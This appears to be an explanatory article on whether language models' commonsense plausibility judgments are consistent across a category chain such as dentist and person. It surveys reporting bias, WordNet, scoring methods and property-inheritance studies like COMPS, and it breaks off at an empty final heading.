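# Coherence of commonsense judgments in language models, and the use of taxonomies to test and improve it

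## Graded commonsense judgments, categories and what consistency means

Commonsense judgments are the judgments people make, mostly without noticing, about what does and does not happen in the ordinary world, such as that a person breathes and a thought does not. People know that a dentist breathes without having read about it, because dentists are people. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn from text and make such judgments too, but theirs are not always consistent. Porada, Suleman and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction*, found models that rated "a person breathing" plausible and "a dentist breathing" implausible. The subject here is how far a model's judgments about related concepts agree, and whether an existing hierarchy of categories can reveal or correct the disagreements.

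A pretrained language model is a neural network, in effect a very large adjustable formula, which its developers have trained to predict missing or next words in a large body of text. BERT and RoBERTa, released in 2018 and 2019, fill in blanks. The GPT models predict the next word, and a model of that kind assigns a probability to a whole sentence by multiplying its predictions together:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

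The model assigns one number to "the dentist breathes" and another to "the thought breathes" without being asked about breathing. Porada (2025) explains in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* that researchers get a model to do a particular task by training it further, giving it the task as text, or both. Further training on examples of the task is called fine-tuning, and it changes the numbers inside the network. A prompt doesn't change them. The user writes something like "Is it plausible that a dentist breathes?" and reads what the model produces next. The dentist result came from RoBERTa after fine-tuning on events from Wikipedia, so it concerns a 2019 model, not a present-day chatbot.

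### Plausibility

Plausibility is how unsurprising an event or statement would be in the world, and it is a matter of degree. *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (Eichel and Schulte im Walde, 2024) gives the example that eating a strawberry is highly plausible, eating a pebble is less so, and eating a skyscraper is not plausible at all. Whether anyone actually ate a pebble is a question of truth, which is separate from plausibility. An event also doesn't have to be typical to be plausible. A dentist breathing helium is odd, but a reader can easily picture it, so a good judge of plausibility must accept it. Yorick Wilks, an early researcher on computers and language, described the aim in 1975 as "to prefer the normal, but to accept the unusual".

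Models' plausibility judgments are compared with human ratings, which are themselves somewhat imprecise. Eichel and Schulte im Walde took subject-verb-object events from Wikipedia, scrambled others to make nonsense, and paid raters to score each event on a sliding scale from 1 to 5. The slider started in the middle, and the researchers discarded answers left there so that every rating took a side. After cleaning, they had 15,571 ratings of 1,733 events, about nine per event. Raters tended to call events plausible and disagreed more about the implausible ones. They also rated abstract events as more plausible than concrete ones, perhaps because a concrete event, such as a fish throwing an elephant, is easier to rule out. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) also uses graded human ratings of how probable a scenario is, in order to study what language models represent internally. Because human ratings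 are imprecise, a small gap between a model's score and the average rating may mean nothing. A large gap between a model's scores for two events that people rate alike is stronger evidence of inconsistency.

### Reporting bias

Counting how often text mentions something is a poor way to judge its plausibility, because people do not write most about what happens most. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) reports that in roughly a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurred 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. "Was late" occurred about fifteen times as often as "was on time". A program that extracts general claims from text extracted the claim that a person may have eyes 934,721 times, and the claim that a person may have a spleen 1,568 times. Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch between the world and its description reporting bias. They trace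 it partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that a speaker should give as much information as the occasion needs and no more. Hardly anyone writes that people breathe, because everyone knows it, but a death is new information. People also write about what interests them, so they mention murder more than hugging.

Text can imply obvious facts without stating them. For example, "Both my legs hurt" implies that the speaker has two legs. A system that generalises across many such sentences might recover these unstated facts, which is a reason to expect more of language models than of simple counts.

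Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested that expectation on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They collected the verbs each model supplied after openings such as "The person is", and compared the scores with estimates, based on published US statistics, of how often people do these things in a lifetime. The models were closer to these estimates than raw text counts were for blinking and eating, but further from them for thinking and breathing. They scored dying even higher than its frequency in text would justify. Across all actions, the raw counts were closer to the estimates than any of the three models. On a measure of distance between distributions, where zero means identical, the counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77 each. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that a model's word score does not estimate how often an event occurs. Researchers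 nonetheless use such scores as a stand-in for plausibility, so the result casts doubt on that practice at least as much as on the models.

*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models, including PaLM and GPT-3, on the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome certain kinds of reporting bias. Colour is a narrow test, though, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of breathing with dying on models from 2025 or 2026. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) still uses murder and breathing as its stock example, but it studies models that combine images with text and looks for the same omissions in their training data. People can have the same difficulty. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research showing that blind people's beliefs about the colours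 of animals match the inadequate information in what sighted people say.

### Taxonomies and knowledge graphs

A reader who has never seen a sentence about a dentist breathing can still infer that dentists breathe, because dentists are people. A taxonomy records such category links. Most of this research uses WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller and colleagues began at Princeton in 1985. It sorts words into groups of synonyms, one group for each sense, and links each group of nouns to a more general one. The more general term is called the hypernym and the more specific one the hyponym. Following these links upward from a noun gives its category chain, which always ends at "entity". Princeton no longer develops WordNet, but other groups maintain versions of it.

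For the dentist the chain runs, with a few of WordNet's intermediate steps left out:

dentist → medical practitioner → health professional → professional → person → organism → entity

The lowest link also appears in ConceptNet's entry *en dentist (n)*, and the next in its entry *en medical practitioner (n)*. The step up to "professional" also appears in the online dictionary HyperDic, under *health_professional*. ConceptNet also files dentists under "prescriber" and "dental school graduate", so anyone who tests a model along a chain has to choose which chain to use.

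ConceptNet is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as concepts joined by labelled relations. Its many relations include "is a type of" and one that connects a thing to its location. Its entry for *en doctor* draws on WordNet, several editions of Wiktionary, volunteers from the Open Mind Common Sense project, and players of a word game. The mix of sources shows in places. For example, the terms related to "dentist" include "antidentite", a joke from the sitcom *Seinfeld*. Wikidata, the knowledge graph that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, focuses more on particular people, places and works, and separates "is an instance of" from "is a subclass of". A taxonomy with explicit rules about what follows from its links is called an ontology.

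The most natural such rule is property inheritance, which extends a property of a category to its members. If every person has lungs, every dentist has lungs. But plausibility does not reliably carry over between a category and its members. Porada and colleagues point out that a person may plausibly give birth while a man may not, and that a baby may plausibly fit inside a shoebox while a person may not. In the shoebox case, the inference from baby to person is sound if "a person" means at least one person, because babies are people, but it fails if the phrase means a typical person, which is how most readers take it. A link in a taxonomy is therefore evidence about plausibility but does not settle it. One can reasonably expect plausibility to change in an orderly way along the chain, so that "an organism breathes" is a little less plausible than "a person breathes", and "an entity breathes"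 is less plausible still.

### Accuracy, consistency and coherence

An answer is accurate if it matches the world, or what people say about the world. A set of answers is consistent if it breaks no stated rule that relates them, whether or not the answers are accurate. Coherence is consistency across a whole body of related judgments, including their degrees. The invented answers below show how much these properties can differ. The rule for the yes-or-no cases is that whatever every person does, every dentist does.

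| Invented answer | Description | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "No person breathes. No dentist breathes." | Consistent but false | The statements fit the rule and each other, and both are wrong. |
| "Every person breathes. I can't say about dentists." | True but incomplete | Nothing is wrong, but the model has not drawn the conclusion. |
| "Every person breathes. Every dentist is a person. No dentist breathes." | Contradictory | Two statements are true, and together they rule out the remaining one. |
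| Out of 100: person breathes air, 98; dentist breathes air, 97; dentist breathes helium, 35; thought breathes car, 1 | Coherent in degree | Similar events get similar scores, and the odd event falls between the ordinary and the absurd. |

Grading statement by statement would give the contradictory answer two out of three and the consistent but false answer zero. Consistency is also easy to achieve without accuracy. A model that scored every event at 50 would be useless, yet it would never score an event differently for a dentist than for a person. A consistency score can count in a model's favour only alongside an accuracy score.

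Researchers sometimes describe these judgments as a model's beliefs. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, for instance, says that models trained on text "incorrectly believe" that people murder more than they breathe. The word is convenient because it refers to what stays the same when someone rephrases the question, rather than to the wording of a single answer. In this working sense, a belief is a judgment that a model gives stably and uses in related judgments. The term implies nothing about consciousness, and philosophers have proposed stricter criteria for belief.

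Even the thin sense can be hard to meet. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models everyday tasks in which an eye-catching but irrelevant detail, often a number, competes with an unstated practical requirement. For example, someone who walks to the car wash leaves the car behind. The detail often misled the models. In many of these cases, though, the model could produce the relevant piece of common sense once the researchers removed the original framing. A model that has the right answer available but does not use it only partly believes that answer, at best.

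### Verbs and classes of nouns

Researchers used categories to fill gaps in text before neural language models existed. According to Porada, probabilities from simple web counts correlate with human plausibility judgments at about 0.6 for frequent word pairs and close to zero for infrequent pairs. Text data is sparse, so "eat a meatball" may never occur in a collection that contains "eat food" and "eat an apple". In a 1993 doctoral thesis and later papers, Philip Resnik addressed this by proposing that a verb's preferences attach to classes of nouns. "Eat" prefers foods, which include meatballs.

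Resnik's method, in the 1997 version that Porada sets out, has three steps. It begins with how choosy a verb *v* is, by comparing the classes *c* of its direct objects with the classes of objects in general:

strength(v) = sum over all c of P(c | v) × log [P(c | v) / P(c)]

It then works out how much of that choosiness each class accounts for:

association(v, c) = P(c | v) × log [P(c | v) / P(c)] ÷ strength(v)

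Finally, the plausibility of a verb with a given noun is the highest association among all the classes to which the noun belongs. Suppose, with invented figures and only two classes, that foods make up 10% of all direct objects but 80% of the objects of "eat". With logarithms to base 2, food contributes 0.8 × log 8 = 2.4, and everything else contributes 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9), or about −0.43. The strength of "eat" is the sum, about 1.97. Dividing each contribution by this sum gives an association of 1.22 with food and −0.22 with non-food. "Meatball" is a food, so it scores 1.22 even if it never occurs after "eat". On real text, the classes with the highest association were sensible ones, such as persons for "warn a driver" and writings for both "write a letter" and "read an article".

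The same formula applies to subjects. Every class that contains "person" also contains "dentist", so the highest score for "dentist" is at least as high as the highest score for "person". The formula therefore cannot rate "person" as a plausible subject of "breathes" and "dentist" as an implausible one. For the same reason, it rates "man" as at least as plausible as "person" as the subject of "gives birth".

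## Reading a plausibility judgment out of a language model

Resnik's formula gives a plausibility score directly, but a neural language model gives only probabilities for words, so a researcher has to decide how to turn those into a judgment about an event. Five methods are common, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same model. The example for each is "The nanny tutored the boy", which people find more plausible than "The boy tutored the nanny".

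### The probability of a sentence

The simplest score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole sentence. Logarithms turn the product of word probabilities into a sum:

score(sentence) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each x is a token, meaning a word or a piece of one. In the example, the sum includes the log-probability of "nanny" after "The", of "tutored" after "The nanny", and so on. BERT and RoBERTa predict a blanked-out token from the words on both sides of it, so researchers blank out each token in turn and add up log P(xᵢ | the other tokens). *Event knowledge in large language models* also blanked out the later pieces of the same word, because those pieces would make the token too easy to predict.

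Sentence length and word frequency distort this score. Each additional token lowers the score, and a rare word lowers it a lot. Suppose a model gives "person" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after "The" and "dentist" 1 in 20,000, and gives "breathes" 1 in 5,000 after either noun. The verb fits both nouns equally well, but "The person breathes" is twenty times as probable as "The dentist breathes". Dividing the score by the number of tokens removes most of the penalty for length but not the penalty for rare words.

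Comparing two sentences made of the same words avoids much of the problem. Researchers call these minimal pairs, and also use them to test what models know about the properties of things. *Event knowledge in large language models* used them to test five models released between 2018 and 2023, from BERT to MPT. When swapping the nouns produced an impossible event, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", the models scored the plausible version higher in 93% to 98% of pairs, and people did so in all of them. When the swap produced an event that was only unlikely, as with the nanny and the boy, the models scored the plausible version higher in 74% to 84% of pairs, and people did so in 95%.

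The scores are a much weaker measure of plausibility outside such pairs. A model's scores for the plausible and implausible versions of a sentence correlated at between 0.57 and 0.95, so when the plausible version scored high, the implausible one usually did too. For human ratings, the correlation was slightly negative. The words themselves evidently account for most of a model's score.

That makes one of the study's more encouraging results harder to interpret. Scores for active and passive forms of a sentence ("The teacher bought the laptop", "The laptop was bought by the teacher") correlated at 0.79 to 0.93, close to the human 0.96, and the study concludes that models generalise well across grammatical form. But the two forms share nearly all their words, and BERT's scores for sentences like the nanny example correlated at 0.95 with its scores for the swapped versions, higher than its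 correlation for active and passive. Shared words could therefore produce much of the agreement even if a model doesn't represent who did what. When the researchers replaced the words with near-synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer", the correlation fell to between 0.27 (BERT) and 0.56 (MPT and RoBERTa), while the human figure was 0.90. The synonym result is more relevant to comparing sentences about dentists and persons, because moving along a category chain also changes the noun.

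One remedy is to score only part of the sentence. Log P("breathes" | "The dentist") leaves out the rarity of "dentist", and in the invented example it is the same for both nouns. The result can depend on which part is scored. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) gave models the sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail", either after a sentence about the girl's canary costume or after one that said only that she was cute. The models gave "beak" a higher probability after the costume sentence in 90% to 99% of such items, but gave the whole sentence a higher probability there in only 76% to 84%. The whole-sentence score is less sensitive to the context because, once "beak" has appeared, a yellow tail is easy to predict in either case.

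### Asking the model

A researcher can also put the question in a prompt. For a yes-or-no question the graded score is the relative probability of "Yes":

score = P(Yes | question) ÷ [P(Yes | question) + P(No | question)]

If a model asked whether "The nanny tutored the boy" is plausible gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The remaining probability belongs to other words, which the formula ignores. Alternatively, the prompt can ask for a rating from 1 to 7. The researcher then takes the number that the model writes or, where the probabilities are available, the average rating:

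average rating = 1 × P(1 | question) + 2 × P(2 | question) + … + 7 × P(7 | question)

A model that divides its probability equally between 6 and 7 for the nanny sentence rates it 6.5.

Prompts get around the penalty for rare words, at least in principle, but they bring in the wording of the question. Kauf and colleagues compared prompts with log-probabilities on Mistral, Falcon and MPT, in versions with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They tested each as a base model, trained only to predict text, and after instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. The results for Mistral on pairs like the nanny's were:

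| Method | Base | Instruction-tuned | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the sentence | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| "Which sentence is more plausible?" | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Yes or no, with a definition of plausibility | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Yes or no, without a definition | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

In the last row, a model had to answer correctly for both sentences of a pair, so guessing scores only 0.25. The best figure in the table comes from a prompt, but that prompt did not work elsewhere. Falcon and MPT performed at chance with every prompt, although they gave the plausible sentence the higher log-probability in 71% to 79% of the same pairs. Log-probability was therefore more dependable, though not always more accurate. Instruction tuning did not improve its results, and on these pairs it lowered Mistral's score by nine points.

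Yes-or-no questions may be a problem partly because a model can favor one of the two words. For example, if a model's relative probability of "Yes" is 0.9 for the nanny tutoring the boy and 0.7 for the boy tutoring the nanny, it answers "Yes" to both and fails the pair, even though it ranked them correctly. Recording only the answers would hide the correct ranking.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already found that models' answers to questions about language were worse than the judgments implied by their probabilities. They concluded that a failed prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. They also pointed out that companies increasingly offer models without access to the full probabilities, which leaves prompting as the only method. The gap may well have narrowed, because current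 chatbots follow instructions far better than a Mistral model from 2023, but I found no study that repeats the comparison on the leading models of 2026.

### Scorers and probes

A fine-tuned scorer learns from events labelled plausible or implausible. The network turns the sentence into a list of numbers, h, and a last step turns that list into a score between 0 and 1:

plausibility = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

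Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and usually adjusts the rest of the network too. If w · h + b is 2 for the nanny sentence, its plausibility is about 0.88. The RoBERTa model that judged it implausible for a dentist to breathe was a scorer of this kind. Such a scorer needs no prompt, and training can teach it to discount word frequency. It also learns the peculiarities of the training events, so a mistake may come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

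A probe leaves the network unchanged and looks at its activations, the numbers that it computes while processing a sentence. *Is This Just Fantasy?* built probes from pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, for example a probable and an impossible way of baking a cake. The researchers recorded the activations r at the final full stop of each sentence and averaged the differences:

v = average of (r for the probable sentence − r for the impossible sentence)

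A new sentence's score is the dot product r · v, calculated by multiplying the matching entries of r and v and adding the results. If "The nanny tutored the boy" scores higher than "The boy tutored the nanny", the probe has correctly identified the plausible event.

A probe depends heavily on its training examples. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, probes trained on impossible events did worse on merely unlikely ones, and probes trained only on active sentences did much worse on passive ones. A probe may also pick up information that the model never uses. *Is This Just Fantasy?* offers preliminary evidence against that worry. Gemma-2-2B normally completed "Someone measured the furniture using a" with "tape measure", but when the researchers used a difference vector to push its activations towards the impossible, the completions included "telescope".

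### Impossible and improbable events

In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested whether models rank an unusual event above an impossible one. They varied the last word of sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …". A doctor is the typical discoverer, and a guest would be unusual but possible. Medication and stamps cannot discover anything, although "medication" is related to the topic, unlike "guest".

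They compared log-probabilities in dozens of base models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on 154 English pairs of each type. When the choice was between "doctor" and "stamp", every model favoured the possible sentence in at least 95% of pairs. When it was between "guest" and "medication", every model did worse than chance, with scores from 17% for Gemma-2-9B to 43% for one of the BLOOM models. Larger models did no better. In the Pythia family, the fully trained model with 14 million parameters scored 30% and the one with 12 billion scored 29%. The larger model had scored 46% before any training, so training made it worse at this comparison. Favouring words that fit the topic helps a model predict text, but it does not reliably separate possible events from impossible ones.

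The results of *Is This Just Fantasy?* agree with this, although they seem to contradict it at first. In models with at least two billion parameters, the study's difference vectors sorted sentences into probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical as well as sentence probabilities did, and often much better. The study also tried both methods on adversarial pairs that Michaelov and colleagues had used, such as research funded by a microscope and research funded by a traveller. The probabilities were wrong there too, while the vectors reliably separated the two events. Both studies included models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families. The models' activations therefore contain enough information to tell the two kinds of event apart, even though their predictions don't reliably do so.

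The two papers also use different terms. Michaelov and colleagues call a microscope that funds research impossible. *Is This Just Fantasy?* calls it inconceivable and reserves "impossible" for events that break the laws of nature, such as baking a cake inside a freezer. During training, models learn to separate inconceivable events from the rest early, and improbable events from impossible ones last. A model's success on examples like the microscope is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on examples like the freezer.

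The vectors also predicted graded human judgments better than sentence probability did. The researchers used each measure from Gemma-2-9B to predict what share of people would call a scenario possible, after fitting the predictions to people's answers about other scenarios. Only 5% of people thought that someone could clean a cloud. The vectors predicted 9%, and sentence probability predicted 57%. Similarly, 5% thought that someone could stay awake for five years, while the vectors predicted 25% and sentence probability predicted 60%.

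Which reading should count as the model's judgment is still disputed. The text that a user receives comes from the predictions, so their errors matter to anyone who relies on that text. The vectors show that the distinction is present in the network, but the researchers needed sentences already labelled by experts to find it. By the working definition of belief, the vectors are good evidence that a model holds the judgment stably, but so far only preliminary evidence that the model uses it.

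### Ambiguous and figurative sentences

Plausibility also helps people decide what a sentence means. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, used ambiguous Turkish sentences like "The bodyguard of the model, who ran away from reporters, was very strong". The Turkish grammar allows either person to have run away, but a fashion model is more likely to flee reporters. After exclusions, 86 native speakers read 40 such sentences and chose which person had done the action described. Their choices shifted strongly towards the more plausible person.

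For three language models, including Qwen3-30B, Karakaş compared two continuations, each of which spelled out one reading:

preference = average log-probability per token of continuation A − average log-probability per token of continuation B

Plausibility had a weak, unstable or reversed effect on this preference. This is evidence that these models don't use plausibility as people do, but only the people answered a question. Karakaş treats the two tasks as parallel rather than identical, and the difference between them may explain some of the gap between people and models.

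*When Men Bite Dogs*, by Keleş and Dinctopal Deniz, reports nearly the opposite result for other Turkish sentences. People sometimes read "the man bit the dog" as if the dog had done the biting. The researchers compared people's reading times with the models' surprisal, the negative log-probability of each word, and found that smaller models such as GPT-2 seemed to rely on plausibility more than people did. Karakaş also tested a Turkish GPT-2. Whether such a model gives plausibility too much or too little weight seems to depend on the sentences and the measure.

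A model and a person may be judging different events when a description can be read figuratively. In *Contextualising (Im)plausible Events Triggers Figurative Language*, Eichel, Rakshit and Schulte im Walde (2026) took 411 events from the earlier set of scrambled and genuine Wikipedia events. They asked 240 people whether each made sense literally, figuratively or not at all. "Heat catches cyclist", for example, is absurd literally but makes sense figuratively in a report of a desert race. People were more likely to find figurative readings for abstract events, which may help explain why raters of the earlier set had found abstract events more plausible.

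Four instruction-tuned models, Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B, matched the majority human label for only 20% to 32% of events. Most of them strongly favoured figurative readings. Mistral never settled on "neither" when the prompt contained no examples. Adding examples made Gemma reject more events and Llama accept more as figurative. All four models are small, and larger ones may do better. Still, a "Yes" to "Is it plausible that a thought breathes?" could reflect a figurative reading of the sentence rather than a false belief about thoughts.

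### Comparing a dentist with a person

If a model seems to accept "a person breathes" but reject "a dentist breathes", the cause may be the method used to extract its judgments rather than its knowledge. A fair test therefore uses the same model version, method and wording for both nouns, and specifies whether the sentences should be read literally. Even then, scoring by the probability of the whole sentence penalises the rarer noun, and scoring only "breathes" given the noun does not remove reporting bias.

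A second scoring method helps show whether a gap comes from the model's knowledge or from how it was measured. If "dentist" scores far below "person" in log-probability but about the same in the relative probability of "Yes", the log-probability gap is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. If the gap appears under both methods and in a probe, word frequency and wording are unlikely to explain it. Agreement between the nouns needs a similar check, because a model that leans towards "Yes" will accept both that a dentist breathes and that a thought breathes.

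## Whether models pass properties from a category to its members

A model that gives similar scores to "a person breathes" and "a dentist breathes" may have inferred that dentists breathe from what it learned about people, or it may have learned each fact separately. To tell which, researchers test models on things no text describes, such as an animal called a "wug" or a property called "daxable". Psychologists have long tested people with invented materials too, and their results affect what to expect of a model.

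### How people pass properties down

In 1969 Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that people store categories as a network. "Is a" links join terrier to dog and dog to mammal, and other links attach properties to categories. On this theory a person stores "breathes" only once, with "animal", and works out that a terrier breathes by following the links up from "terrier". This saves memory but takes time, so people should be slower to confirm a property stored further up. They can store exceptions with the lower category, for example "can't fly" with "penguin".

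Collins and Quillian found such a delay, but other researchers often did not, as Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic (2012) recount in *Semantic Memory Redux*. A rival theory holds that people store a list of features with each concept and compare the lists. On this theory, people judge that an Airedale is an animal because it moves, breathes and reproduces, and the similarity of the two concepts matters more than the number of links between them. Murphy and colleagues taught people invented categories, so that nobody could rely on memorised facts. The delay did not appear in three of their four experiments, including one with nested categories of artificial bugs. It appeared only when people had memorised the hierarchy as pairs of category names. They concluded that people can reason along a hierarchy but avoid it whenever possible. People have little alternative when they encounter something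 entirely new. Someone who hears that a friend has bought a muffelet, a new kind of dog, will assume that it has four legs and probably barks.

Similarity also affects how readily people extend a property from a category to its members. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) describes the psychologist Steven Sloman's 1998 finding that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds. Sloman concluded that people may be judging similarity without consulting a stored hierarchy.

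People can be more confident in a general statement than in a special case of it. In *The inverse conjunction fallacy* (Jönsson and Hampton, 2006), people often accepted a statement about all sofas but not the same statement about all uncomfortable handmade sofas. When they accepted both, they tended to be more confident in the one about all sofas. Jönsson and Hampton attribute this to intensional reasoning, in which people judge by what a description brings to mind rather than by the set of things it covers.

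### Invented animals

In *COMPS*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) tested property inheritance in 22 models, from BERT to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. They began with properties that volunteers had listed for everyday concepts. The volunteers had listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals, the kind of gap that reporting bias would predict. After researchers filled such gaps by hand, the collection covered 3,645 properties of 521 concepts.

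Each test pairs a concept that has a property with one that lacks it. If the property is having stripes and the first concept is a zebra, the second might be a horse (close in WordNet), a deer (many shared properties), a giraffe (a word that occurs in similar text) or a bat (chosen at random). The property's score is its log-probability given the words before it, for example log P("has hooves" | "A horse"). The model is correct if it gives the property a higher score after the concept that has it.

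The test has three stages. The model first judges known concepts, then an invented animal assigned to a known kind, and finally two invented animals of different kinds. At the last stage, the animal without the property is a distractor, introduced either before the correct animal or between it and the conclusion. The table gives GPT-J's scores for "has hooves" in one example, along with the average accuracy of all 22 models on animals. Guessing would score 50%.

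| What the model reads | Score after the correct animal | Score after the wrong animal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A horse, or a dog | −3.83 | −4.96 | 67.1% |
| A fep is a horse, or a fep is a dog | −2.15 | −3.39 | 68.9% |
| A wug is a dog, then a fep is a horse | −2.92 (fep) | −2.90 (wug) | 59.2% |
| A fep is a horse, then a wug is a dog | −3.62 (fep) | −3.09 (wug) | 47.2% |

The models averaged 68.4% across all known concepts, not just animals. They did well when the wrong concept was random and much worse when it was similar to the right one. No model scored above 76% on any type of similar pair, and GPT-J, the best overall, answered correctly against all four alternatives only 53% of the time.

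Introducing one invented animal did not lower accuracy, but a model could succeed on this test without inheritance, by association alone. Only the correct version mentions a horse, and "horse" and "hooves" often appear together in text. With two invented animals, both versions mention the horse and the dog, and differ only in which invented animal gets the hooves. Accuracy then fell to 59.2% with the distractor first and 47.2% with it in between.

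Models also did not need to know the underlying fact to answer correctly about invented animals. In cases where a model had wrongly favoured the animal without the property, it still chose correctly 41.3% of the time with one invented animal, and 55.6% or 42.8% with two, depending on the position of the distractor. Misra and colleagues take this as a sign that the models relied on shortcuts. Guessing would be right half the time, though, so these figures show little unless compared with cases where the model did know the fact. The averages imply that accuracy in those cases was roughly 82% with one invented animal and, with two, 61% when the distractor came first and 49% when it came in between. Knowing the fact therefore helped a great deal with one invented animal, but hardly at all with two.

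The GPT-type models tended to give the property to whichever animal the text had mentioned last. GPT-J did worst, answering correctly only about 24% of the time with the distractor in between, even on facts it knew. Larger models in the GPT-2 and GPT-J families were more prone to this error. GPT-3, with up to 175 billion parameters, also did worse than chance on a smaller sample, and the GPT-3.5 models were no better overall. Changing the invented words or replacing "a" with "a type of" made little difference.

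This does not show that the models lacked category knowledge, because the hardest stage tests memory for the sentence as well as inheritance. A model that loses track of which animal is the fep will fail regardless of what it has learned about horses. Misra and colleagues did not test people on these sentences and leave open whether people would resist the distraction.

### Worked examples and questions

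The models in *COMPS* received no instructions or examples of the task. In *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) gave both to 12 models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Each prompt contained up to six solved examples, whose animals, properties and invented words did not appear in the test.

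However, if the first animal is correct in every example, a model can learn to choose the first animal and ignore the categories. The researchers therefore used one set of examples in which the first animal was always correct and another in which the most recent one was. They then tested each model on cases that followed the pattern and on cases that broke it, where a model that relies on position would fail.

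The models without instruction tuning performed at chance on average when given no examples, even with instructions. They improved steadily when given examples, and came to do about as well on invented animals as on known ones. They had therefore failed earlier partly because they did not recognise the task.

The researchers then turned the same problems into questions. After reading that a wug is a beaver and a dax is a gorilla, the model had to say which of them has a flat tail, and the researchers compared the probabilities of "wug" and "dax". Many models now tended to choose a name by its position. GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B showed the largest gap between cases where this habit gave the right answer and cases where it gave the wrong one, and they were sometimes worse than chance when it gave the wrong one. Misra and colleagues had expected this because the possible answers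 were now the two names, which differ in position. In the original version, the model had to predict a property, so a habit of choosing the first name was less useful.

Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, too, sometimes chose an animal by its position, but they stayed well above chance. The four instruction-tuned models were above chance in both versions. One of them, OLMo-7B-Instruct, favoured the first animal even after six examples in which the second was always correct. A model does not meet the working definition of belief if its answer changes when a statement is rephrased as a question.

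Researchers still use COMPS, mainly for small models. *Baby Scale* (2026) applies it to models trained on the language that individual children hear, and *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a new concept inherits the right property. *XCOMPS* (2025) is a multilingual version. Nobody appears to have published COMPS results for the leading chatbots of 2026. These chatbots may well score highly on the original sentences, since even the small instruction-tuned models of 2024 had largely overcome the problem.

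### Invented properties

COMPS supplies the category link and relies on the model having learned the property, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues invented the property and relied on the model having learned the category link. A typical prompt is "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" Because the property is invented, the model cannot have memorised the answer. Research on real properties cannot rule out memorisation, which is one reason *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) adds an entire invented taxonomy to models' training text to study how category structure arises.

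The researchers used 44 categories, such as bird and garden tool, and 1,281 more specific concepts. For every member of a category they added a non-member. Half of the non-members were similar to the category and half were dissimilar. The researchers measured similarity in two ways, with a separate set of 4,032 pairs for each. The text-based measure compares how words are used and distinguishes the senses of words like "bat". The human-based measure comes from experiments in which people saw three objects and chose the odd one out. On that measure, a bee is more similar to the category "bird" (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

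Four instruction-tuned models took part: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Rodriguez and colleagues scored their answers by the relative probability of "Yes", and calculated four measures:

- Taxonomic sensitivity is the share of pairs for which the score is above 0.5 for a member of the category or below 0.5 for a non-member. It ranged from 0.84 to 0.90 on the text-based pairs and from 0.79 to 0.85 on the human-based pairs.
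- Property sensitivity is the same measure after replacing "are daxable" with "have feps" in half of the prompts. It differed from taxonomic sensitivity by at most 0.01, so the invented word hardly mattered.
- Mismatch sensitivity is the share of correct "No" answers when the two properties differ, as when birds are daxable and the question is whether robins have feps. It ranged from 0.83 to 0.98.
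- The correlation between the score and similarity was 0.26 to 0.42 for text-based similarity and 0.59 to 0.68 for human-based similarity.

The correlations overstate the separate effect of similarity. Members of a category also tend to resemble it, so even a model that used only membership would show some correlation. Comparing members with other members, and non-members with other non-members, is more informative. Given that garden tools are daxable, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.99 for shovels and 0.76 for hoses, which are less similar to the category. Among things that are not garden tools, it scored 0.55 for spears and 0.01 for ham. Scores rose with similarity in both groups, but the models' average scores were mostly above 0.5 for members and below 0.5 for non-members. The main exception was Llama-3-8B, which averaged above 0.5 for non-members that people find similar to the category.

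### Swapping activations

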